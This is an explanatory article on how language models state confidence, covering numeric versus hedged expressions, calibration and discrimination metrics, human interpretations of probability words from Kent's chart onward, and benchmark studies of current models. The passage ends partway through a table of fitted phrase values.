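# Numbers or Hedges: Training Language Models to State Their Confidence

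## What does it mean for a model to state its confidence?

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece (a "token") at a time, picking each piece according to the probabilities it computes for the possible continuations. Given a factual question, it usually produces a fluent answer whether or not the answer is right. Its stated confidence is whatever it writes to indicate how likely that answer is to be correct. This can be numeric, such as "72%" or "7 out of 10", or a hedge, which is a word or phrase such as "medium confidence", "quite likely" or "I'm not sure". Developers can ask for either one in the prompt, or they can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on example answers that already include the confidence they want.

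Researchers can also compute a confidence from the token probabilities without asking the model for one. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, average the log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer and exponentiate the result, so an answer made of high-probability tokens scores close to 1. However, companies that sell access to their models often don't release the token probabilities. The probabilities also depend on the wording of an answer, while the user cares about the claim. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali", which express the same answer but split its probability between them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, distinguished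 the two kinds of confidence early on. They called the written kind "verbalized probability" and gave "61%" and "medium confidence" as examples.

A model generates a stated confidence such as "72%" as it does any other text. The number may come from a habit of phrasing that the model picked up in training and have little to do with what it can answer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this weakness to both numbers and hedges. One therefore has to measure whether stated confidence is related to what the model can answer.

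### One answer in five formats

Suppose a model answers that the Sydney Opera House opened in 1973, and a developer gives that training answer a confidence label of 0.72. The label is a probability, commonly estimated by counting how often the model repeats the same answer. The developer writes the target text from this label, and the same label can produce very different targets.

| Format | Target text |
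|---|---|
| Percentage after the answer | The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973. Confidence: 72%. |
| Category | The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973. Confidence: high. |
| Hedge appended as a sentence | The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973. It is quite likely. |
| Hedge woven into the claim | The Sydney Opera House quite likely opened in 1973. |
| Refusal | I don't know when the Sydney Opera House opened. |

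The two hedged versions follow *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, in which Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models on both. Their phrase map, a rule that assigns a probability or range of probabilities to each hedge, uses "quite likely" for probabilities above 0.70 and up to 0.80, "likely" for those just below, and "very likely" for those just above.

Only the percentage gives the reader the exact figure of 0.72. "High" covers whatever range the developer chose for it, and a reader who has never seen the phrase map has to guess what "quite likely" means. The refusal omits both the number and the answer, which had a 72% chance of being useful. Weaving hedges into the text has one advantage that the table doesn't show, because its example contains a single claim. In a paragraph with five claims, a woven hedge shows which one is shaky, while a percentage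 at the end does not.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Of the answers it gives with 72% confidence, 72 in 100 are right. Calibration describes a set of answers, so we can't tell from the Opera House answer alone whether the model is calibrated.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The scorer sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, typically ten bins of equal width, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

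$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 72% confidence in fifty of them and gets 30 right (60%), a gap of 0.12. It states 95% confidence in the other fifty and gets 45 right (90%), a gap of 0.05. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.085, because the groups are the same size. On real data, the ECE shifts somewhat when the bin edges change, which is a long-standing criticism of the measure.

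Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, and vice versa. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that states 0.6 confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, so it has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Conversely, halving every confidence stated by a model with perfect discrimination can ruin its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged.

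Someone deciding which answers to check needs discrimination, meaning confidence that separates correct answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. Bringing the errors down to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones. In the published results they reviewed on realistic factual questions, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, so the simulated model is roughly representative of the field.

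### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. For the Opera House answer at 72%, the score is (1 − 0.72)² = 0.0784 if the answer is right and 0.72² = 0.5184 if it is wrong. If answers of this sort are right 72% of the time, the average score is 0.72 × 0.0784 + 0.28 × 0.5184 = 0.2016.

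Could the model do better by writing something other than 72%? Call the stated probability *p* and the true rate *q*. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on what the model writes. The first is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive everywhere else, so 72% is the best statement. Writing 90% raises the average penalty to 0.2340, and writing 100% raises it to 0.28. This scoring rule is called proper because reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Many sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, writing 72% would give an average penalty of 0.4032 and writing 100% would give only 0.28, so training on that rule would teach a model to overstate its confidence.

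The formula also shows that the 0.2016 comes entirely from the model's uncertainty and includes no calibration error. A random guesser on four-option questions who always writes "25%" averages 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which is a better Brier score than that of a perfectly calibrated model that writes 72% on everything and gets 72% right. The score combines calibration with the forecaster's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it should not be read as a measure of calibration alone.

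Someone has to turn a hedge into a number before scoring it, and the score depends on which number they choose. If "quite likely" is read as 0.75, the middle of its range in the phrase map above, the expected score for the Opera House answer is 0.2025. If the same words are read as 0.60, the expected score is 0.2160.

### Decisiveness and faithfulness

Everything so far compares a statement with the facts. One can also compare it with the model's own uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, set up this comparison with two quantities, each between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is how certain an answer sounds, which they define as the probability a reader would give the claim judging only by the response. The model's own confidence is a matter of consistency: they put the same question to the model 20 more times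 and take the share of new answers that do not contradict the first. Faithfulness is then

$$1 - \bigl|\text{decisiveness} - \text{own confidence}\bigr|$$

averaged over the claims if the answer makes several. If 72% of the repeat answers are compatible with 1973, a flat "It opened in 1973" has a decisiveness of about 1 and a faithfulness of 0.72. With "quite likely" heard as 0.75, faithfulness rises to 0.97. The vocabulary in this area is treacherous: *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" for the same quantity, which has nothing to do with whether the answers are correct.

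A model's stated confidence can be calibrated without being faithful to how consistently the model answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 72 right, and writes "72%" after each answer. Its ECE is zero. Suppose also that, when asked each question many times, it always gives the same answer on 60 of them but repeats its answer only 30% of the time on the other 40. Then 72% is too low for its consistency on the first group and far too high for the second, and average faithfulness is about 0.66.

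The reverse case comes from a thought experiment in the same 2024 paper. A model trained on conspiracy channels has learned a false claim and repeats it on every attempt. If it states the claim without hedging, the answer has a faithfulness of 1 but also a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. To be calibrated, the model would have to say something like "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which would misrepresent how consistently it gives that answer.

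The argument for choosing faithfulness over calibration is that it is more feasible. If a model cannot distinguish its true answers from its false ones, requiring calibration pushes it towards the same hedge on everything, whereas it can always report its consistency. But a reader who sees "certain" takes it as a claim about the Opera House, not about what the model would say if asked again. Yona and colleagues accept that a faithful model will still give some wrong answers, which they call "honest mistakes", and hold that only more knowledge will remove them. That is a fair position for a research programme, but it does little to help someone who has acted on a wrong answer.

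Untrained models are not faithful either. The 2024 study averaged faithfulness evenly across levels of the model's own confidence, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. Five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 under an ordinary prompt, and the best score rose to 0.70 when the prompt told them to hedge.

### Current models without special training

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Fifty questions were spatial puzzles, 50 were exact calculations, and 50 asked for a particular word in a well-known text. The last 50 were "unknowable", such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt asked for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100, and it explained that 25 means a random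 guess. Each model went through the set three times. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, went through it once.

The last column below is calculated from the accuracy column. It gives the Brier score of a forecaster who states its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, and so is calibrated but has no discrimination.

| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score if always stating own accuracy |
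|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 |
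| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

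The best models do this well from a prompt alone. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of numbers and gave clearly higher ones to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote either about 25 or a number between 80 and 100, and was right a little over half the time. It was by far the worst, despite being among the newer models.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues make much of the five models that fall behind the random guesser's 0.1875. For the reason given above, that comparison is harsher than it looks. Against the last column, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Flash-Lite clearly lose, Gemini 2.5 Pro ties, and the other twelve give numbers that are worth more than a constant. The benchmark is also small, and the prompt hands the models the figure to write when they are guessing. Refusals needed a ruling as well: the scorers counted each one as a random answer at 25%.

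Models do worse on other tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an ECE of 0.120, and only one model beat a forecaster who always states the base rate. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had an ECE of 0.395, although more reasoning had broadly helped the GPT-5 models in ConfidenceBench. Small models do even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when just asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum answer over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Confidence estimates still carry some information on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances on open conjectures in geometry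 before attempting them, and the estimates ranked the outcomes with an AUROC of 0.714.

All of these are numbers, and the format makes a difference. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B short puzzles in which the evidence does not settle the question. For example, a pencil is in one of three boxes, one box is ruled out, and the model is asked whether the pencil is in the blue one. The model sounded wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it could choose its own words, in 27% when it was given "I don't know" as an option, and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The test covered only this model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and counted any rating below 5 as uncertain. But Tao and colleagues found the same ordering across 80 models, where prompted hedges had lower ECE and higher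 AUROC than prompted numbers. A second language model assigned each hedge its probability, and it tended to give lower probabilities to badly formatted answers from the smallest models, many of which were wrong anyway.

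## What probability do people hear in a word like "likely"?

An organisation can set the numbers in a phrase map, for example by deciding that "likely" means 75%, or researchers can ask people what probability they hear in each phrase. American intelligence analysts tried the first approach decades before anyone wanted language models to express uncertainty.

### Kent's chart

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for such estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack. The chairman and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording,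 and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

Kent told this story and described his remedy in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, began with 11 phrases that seemed to convey 11 levels of probability, and attached odds to each. They soon gave this up because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions, and readers could not have inferred them from the words. Their second chart started from the numbers and had only five levels: "almost certain" (93 ± 6%), "probable" (75 ± 12%), "chances about even" (50 ± 10%), "probably not" (30 ± 10%) and "almost certainly not" (7 ± 5%). Each level had approved synonyms, and "likely" was one for "probable". Kent reserved "possible" for matters on which an analyst could not give odds, and he banned putting modifiers such as "serious" in front of it.

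Even Kent had trouble sticking to his chart, which puts "unlikely" at 30%. His note to readers explains the word as odds of three to one against, or 25%. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision, and he dropped the idea of printing the chart in every estimate. When a later study asked 23 NATO officers what they understood by sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", they did not use Kent's scale, although they knew it.

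Official maps from words to probabilities have multiplied since, and they disagree. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reports that "likely" covers 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% for NATO. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews experiments in which people's readings matched the IPCC's table poorly, and only slightly better when they had the table in front of them. Fine-tuning can make a model follow an official map, but it doesn't change how people read the model's answers, so a map for talking to the public has to start from how people interpret the words.

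### Asking people

For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to give each phrase a value from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. He counted a phrase as having a consensus meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Likely" met this standard, with 83% of analysts near 70, but "possibly", with 53% near 50, and "serious possibility" did not. The policy officers, who read estimates, consistently gave lower probabilities than the analysts who wrote them. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90 among analysts and 80 among policy officers.

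Language-model researchers have borrowed a more casual survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider. He asked his social media connections, mostly undergraduates, to assign a probability to each of 17 phrases, and 123 people replied. He published the medians and the middle half of the answers on the University of Illinois page *Perception of Probability Words*. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) lists the same medians with a spread that looks like a standard deviation.

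| Phrase | Kent's chart | Survey median | Middle half of answers | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93 | 95 | 90–98 | ±10.9 |
| Highly likely | 93 | 90 | 80–95 | ±8.4 |
| Very good chance | – | 80 | 75–90 | ±10.8 |
| Likely | 75 | 70 | 65–75 | ±11.3 |
| Probable | 75 | 70 | 60–75 | ±14.7 |
| About even | 50 | 50 | 50–50 | ±4.9 |
| Probably not | 30 | 25 | 15–30 | ±14.4 |
| Unlikely | 30 | 20 | 10–30 | ±15.0 |
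| Improbable | 30 | 10 | 5–22.5 | ±17.5 |
| Highly unlikely | – | 5 | 5–10 | ±17.3 |

The medians for the high phrases are within five points of Kent's chart. Those for the low phrases differ from it more, and the median for "improbable" is 20 points lower. The medians are round numbers because 86% of all answers ended in 0 or 5.

In the "highly unlikely" row, half the answers lie between 5 and 10, yet the spread is 17 points, so a few people must have given very high numbers. Some of these are probably mistakes. In a smaller dataset of the same kind, the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words Dataset*, one student put "almost certain" at 10 and "highly likely" at 90. Answers like that barely affect a median, but they do affect an average or a standard deviation.

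Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018, with samples of 11 to 683 people. They kept the 35 expressions that at least four studies had covered and averaged the answers for each with a random-effects model, which allows the true mean to differ from study to study. The averages run from 7.24% for "impossible" to 94.79% for "definite", with the rest spaced fairly evenly in between. The average for "impossible" is above zero because answers can only err upwards.

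Vogel and colleagues call the result a "common 'across-study' consensus". That seems generous, since for 29 of the 35 expressions the studies differed by more than chance would explain. The order of the expressions holds up better. They cite a comparison of British, Greek and Malaysian samples in which people ranked 23 expressions similarly but gave them quite different numbers. This matters for training because discrimination depends only on the order of a model's confidence levels, so hedges can separate good answers from bad ones even when people disagree on their exact values.

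### Why one number per phrase is not enough

The simplest problem is that listeners differ. One person may take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%, to use the example in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, and each may be fairly consistent from one occasion to the next. The Brier score gives a way to price this disagreement. If listeners hear numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the claim is right with probability *q*, their average score is

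$$(\mu - q)^2 + \sigma^2 + q(1-q)$$

Suppose the model says "likely" about the Opera House answer, which is right 72% of the time. If everyone heard that as 0.70, the average score would be 0.2020. With the survey's spread of 0.113, it is 0.2148. The disagreement worsens the score as much as if every listener had heard a number 11 points off. A model that writes "72%" avoids this, at least with readers who take the number at face value.

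The same person also hears different numbers in different contexts, so averaging over more people would not fix the problem. Weber and Hilton asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when using the same words, such as "slight chance", to describe the chance of warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. The answers depended on how common and how severe people thought the condition was, and *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990) reports strong context effects that neither factor explains. Base rates also matter outside medicine. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, professional weather forecasters and students read words such as "possible" and "usually" as higher probabilities when the event was more common to begin with. A phrase map gives "likely" the same value in an answer about a rare disease as in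 one about a capital city.

Politeness makes these words harder to interpret. Teigen describes research in which doctors say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognize the understatement and assume a higher probability. A patient who does the same with a model trained to match each phrase to a literal probability will overestimate the danger.

A percentage makes clear what probability the speaker means, but context still affects how people interpret it. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, gave people experts' numeric forecasts and asked how certain the event felt, on scales without numbers. People's answers changed with the context. In another experiment, described in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people put the probability of catching malaria on a trip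 into words and later recalled the number. Those who thought the trip was to Calcutta remembered a higher number than those who thought it was to Honolulu.

The third difficulty is that some phrases point towards an event and others point away from it, even when they convey the same probability. Teigen calls this directionality. Asked to complete "It is possible that she will win, because...", people tend to mention her strengths, but for "It is uncertain that she will win, because..." they mention her opponent's. Teigen and Brun tested how directionality affects advice. Participants read about Marianne, who was considering a controversial new treatment for migraine. When the treatment was described as having "some possibility" of helping, nearly all said they would recommend it. When it was described as "quite uncertain" to help, only a third did. People put both phrases at a probability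 of about 30–35%, and among participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

If a phrase map puts both expressions at 0.33, a developer could use either one in the training answers without changing any calibration score, but users would take opposite advice from them. Directionality also affects how people combine opinions. People are more confident that a stock will rise when two analysts each call it "rather likely" than when only one does, but they are less confident when two call it "not completely certain" than when one does.

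### A distribution for each phrase

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, deal with the first of these problems by giving each phrase a distribution over probabilities. They use beta distributions, which are curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters. Beta(*a*, *b*) has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*) and gets narrower as the parameters grow. "Maybe", for example, could be Beta(2, 2), a hump centred on 0.5. They fit each curve to survey data by matching the mean and variance of the answers. For "likely", a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.113 would give roughly Beta(10.8, 4.6).

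Wang and colleagues use a rougher example on their conference poster, where "likely" is Beta(4, 1). Its density is 4*s*³, its mean is 0.8, and the chance of a value below *s* is *s*⁴. This reading of "likely" is wide and rather confident, with 34% of the probability above 0.9 and 13% below 0.6.

To measure calibration, Wang and colleagues split each answer across the confidence bins in proportion to the phrase's weight in each bin. An answer marked "likely" counts mostly towards the top bin and a little towards the lower ones. Suppose a model says "likely" 100 times and is right 80 times. The table uses five bins to keep the arithmetic short, while Wang and colleagues use 100 bins.

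| Bin | Weight of "likely" in the bin | Average confidence in the bin | Share correct | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.001 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.024 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.011 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.104 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.029 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.280 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.024 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.590 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.066 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.131, which is surprising because the model's accuracy exactly matches the mean of its phrase. If "likely" meant exactly 0.8, the ECE would be zero. The new measure counts the width of a phrase as error, so even when each phrase's accuracy equals its mean, the ECE is above zero unless every phrase stands for a single probability.

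The penalty is defensible, because a listener who takes "likely" to mean 95% has been misled. It does mean that these values can't be compared with ordinary ECE, but the measure is much less sensitive to the choice of bins. Cutting the five bins above into 100 equal ones leaves the total at 0.131.

### Changing which phrase a speaker uses

If a speaker's numeric confidence is too high, one can correct it by lowering all the numbers. That doesn't work with phrases, because there is no word for a slightly lowered Beta(2, 2). Wang and colleagues instead replace some uses of one phrase with another from the existing vocabulary. For every pair of phrases, they compute how much the ECE would change if the second replaced the first. An optimisation then chooses what share of each phrase's uses to change to each other phrase. It favours the swaps that reduce the error most and penalises moving too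 far from the speaker's usual mix. For example, it might change 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe".

Without the penalty, the lowest-cost fix can be to make everything vague. Wang and colleagues warn against advice that would turn every "present" in a radiologist's report into "maybe". The costs are also approximate, since each is calculated as if no other substitution were made. The method picks the 30% without regard to which answers are wrong, so it can't improve discrimination between right and wrong answers.

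They tried it first on radiologists, using 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, each pair from the same patient within 12 hours. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the more detailed CT report as the truth, and took the meaning of the phrases from a survey of 142 radiologists. CT reports contain hedges too, so they counted a hedged finding as true in proportion to how much of its phrase's distribution lies above 0.5. Under Beta(4, 1), "likely" would count as 94% true.

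The radiologists were generally underconfident about common findings such as atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about ambiguous ones such as infection. They were also underconfident when they used weak phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used strong ones such as "likely". Individual radiologists favoured different words, with one preferring "may" and another "likely". For oedema, fluid in the lungs, the method recommended "may" in place of "present" and "likely". For atelectasis it recommended "may" in place of "absent", although a figure caption in the same paper gives the replaced word as "present", which would make underconfidence worse. The substitutions lowered the Brier score and a version of the ECE on Wang and colleagues' held-out test reports. Nobody has yet checked whether working radiologists would accept or could follow such advice.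 The sample is also unusual because it contains only patients whose doctors ordered a CT scan soon before or after the X-ray.

The second test had language models answer two sets of questions: SciQ, with 1,000 science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, with 817 questions likely to elicit popular misconceptions. The models gave their confidence as either a probability or one of 12 phrases. Wang and colleagues used half of each set to fit the corrections and the other half to test them. For this comparison they replaced each phrase with its mean probability, so the figures are ordinary ECEs.

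| | SciQ: number | SciQ: phrase | SciQ: phrase, corrected | TruthfulQA: number | TruthfulQA: phrase | TruthfulQA: phrase, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Uncorrected phrases were better calibrated than uncorrected numbers every time, as they were in the 80-model comparison by Tao and colleagues. But Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert raw numbers into better ones, removed this advantage by lowering the numbers' ECE to between 0.03 and 0.12. The numbers had been systematically too high, and a few hundred labelled answers were enough to correct them.

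Neither correction made the models much better at spotting their own mistakes. On TruthfulQA, the corrected phrases had a Brier score of 0.21 for all three models, slightly better than the 0.22 or 0.23 a forecaster would get by always stating the model's overall accuracy. These are 2024 models, and newer ones use numbers better, but the limit comes from the method, because swapping phrases can't improve a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

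The source of the 12 phrases also matters. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the list, including a beta distribution for each phrase, and used it for all three models. When they used the University of Illinois survey instead, the ECE, computed with full distributions, rose from 0.09–0.13 to 0.19–0.22 on SciQ and from 0.25–0.30 to 0.37–0.44 on TruthfulQA. They conclude that letting a model rely on its own sense of the phrases is more effective. Part of the gap may come from the measure, since slips in the survey widen its distributions and wider distributions raise the error. The larger problem is that people's sense of the phrases is closer to the survey's than to GPT-4o's. A low error under GPT-4o's definitions helps people only if they and the model mean roughly the same thing by "likely".

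## Do language models use confidence words the way people do?

Interpreting a confidence word and using one accurately are separate abilities. A model may say "likely" means 75% but be right only half the time when it writes "likely" in an answer. To test interpretation, researchers give the model a phrase and ask for a probability. To test use, they collect the model's own hedged answers and check how many are correct, or how consistently the model repeats them. The mismatch between GPT-4o's list of phrases and the University of Illinois survey concerned interpretation. Most models interpret hedges better than they use them.

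### Reading hedges

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested how 19 models interpret 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open ones such as Mistral-7B. In the main prompt, they asked for the probability, as a whole number from 0 to 100, that the event described by the word will happen. They defined 0, 50 and 100 in the prompt because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. Each model answered ten times per word. They compared the answers with averages for people that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies.

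As a group, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave almost the same values to "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated the other words higher than people did. The gap was widest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people. The human average for "possible" is a poor target, though, because some people put the word near 0 and others near 50.

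The gap for the other words can be calculated from sums that Petridis and colleagues report for pairs of opposites. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact complements, their values would add up to 100. The sums are not quite 100 for either people or models, but the models' sums are closer because models rate the words higher. The last column below is half the difference between the people's sum and the models' sum.

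| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average excess per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| Improbable / probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| Unlikely / likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

A five-point excess is small compared with how much people disagree about the same words. But the excess is a bias, so asking more models won't average it out.

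The abstract of the same paper describes the upward bias as a feature of negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the evidence for that is thin. The bias was about 2.1 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, with a p-value of 0.05 and a median difference of only 0.9, and the difference stopped being significant when the prompt also asked for an explanation. In the body of the paper, Petridis and colleagues call the result suggestive. They warn that a patient who hears that side effects are "unlikely" may infer a lower risk than the model's own estimate. This warning assumes that a model answering a medical question matches hedges to probabilities the same way it does when asked about a word alone.

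When asked for an explanation, most models gave steadier answers, but the answers differed more from model to model and the ratings stayed too high. Some of the smaller models misinterpreted the task. In one trial, GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and rated "impossible" at 90%. GPT-OSS-20B once rated "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how likely the prompt's text was to occur in ordinary writing.

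Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a matching phrase, then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. The average distance between the two numbers was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average, and four models did worse than that: GPT-5.4 nano, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B. Larger models within a family seem to do better, since the average error was 4.6 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano.

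This is reassuring for anyone who uses a large model to turn hedges into numbers, though a small model would be a risky choice. Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra this way in their 2024 study of faithfulness. To check it, they rewrote 100 answers to include a hedge, and Gemini Ultra's average scores for each phrase generally agreed with the University of Illinois survey.

Even a model that interprets hedges well can be influenced by the claim being hedged. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belém and colleagues, who had models judge how sure a speaker was from a hedged statement. The models gave the same hedge a higher probability when they took the statement to be true, and the effect was much larger than in people. For example, a judge model with the correct opening date for the Sydney Opera House may assign a higher probability to "It possibly opened in 1973" than to "It possibly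 opened in 1971". That would make the stated confidence of the model being judged look better matched to the facts than it is.

### Writing hedges

In 2024 the main problem with written hedges was that models didn't use them. Yona and colleagues tested Gemini and GPT models on factual questions from PopQA, which covers often obscure people and things, and Natural Questions, which contains questions that real users typed. Under an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, yet they often contradicted themselves when asked again. On PopQA, even the highest average consistency was only about 0.8.

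When the prompt told the models to hedge if uncertain, they hedged, but often on the wrong answers. They hedged some answers that they repeated every time, and stated flatly some that changed from one attempt to the next. Adding examples of good hedging didn't reliably help. On PopQA, four examples raised GPT-4's faithfulness from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53. The instruction to hedge also raised the share of questions the models declined from 1% to about 10%, and the faithfulness scores exclude those questions.

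All these scores judge a model's hedges by what people mean by them. A model might instead give hedges its own consistent meanings. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was nearly sure, a developer who knew this could translate "perhaps" into 95% without losing information. Several later studies looked for such meanings.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tried to learn the confidence value of each phrase from correct and incorrect answers. They started with human values for 115 phrases, merged from four published sources, and prompted models to use phrases from the list in their answers. The human values predicted which answers were right better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.41. They then fitted new values for the phrases to best predict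 whether the answers were right, which raised the AUROC on GSM8K to about 0.6.

The fitted values for GPT-4o on SciQ, the science exam questions, look nothing like the human ones.

| Phrase | Human value | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
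| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

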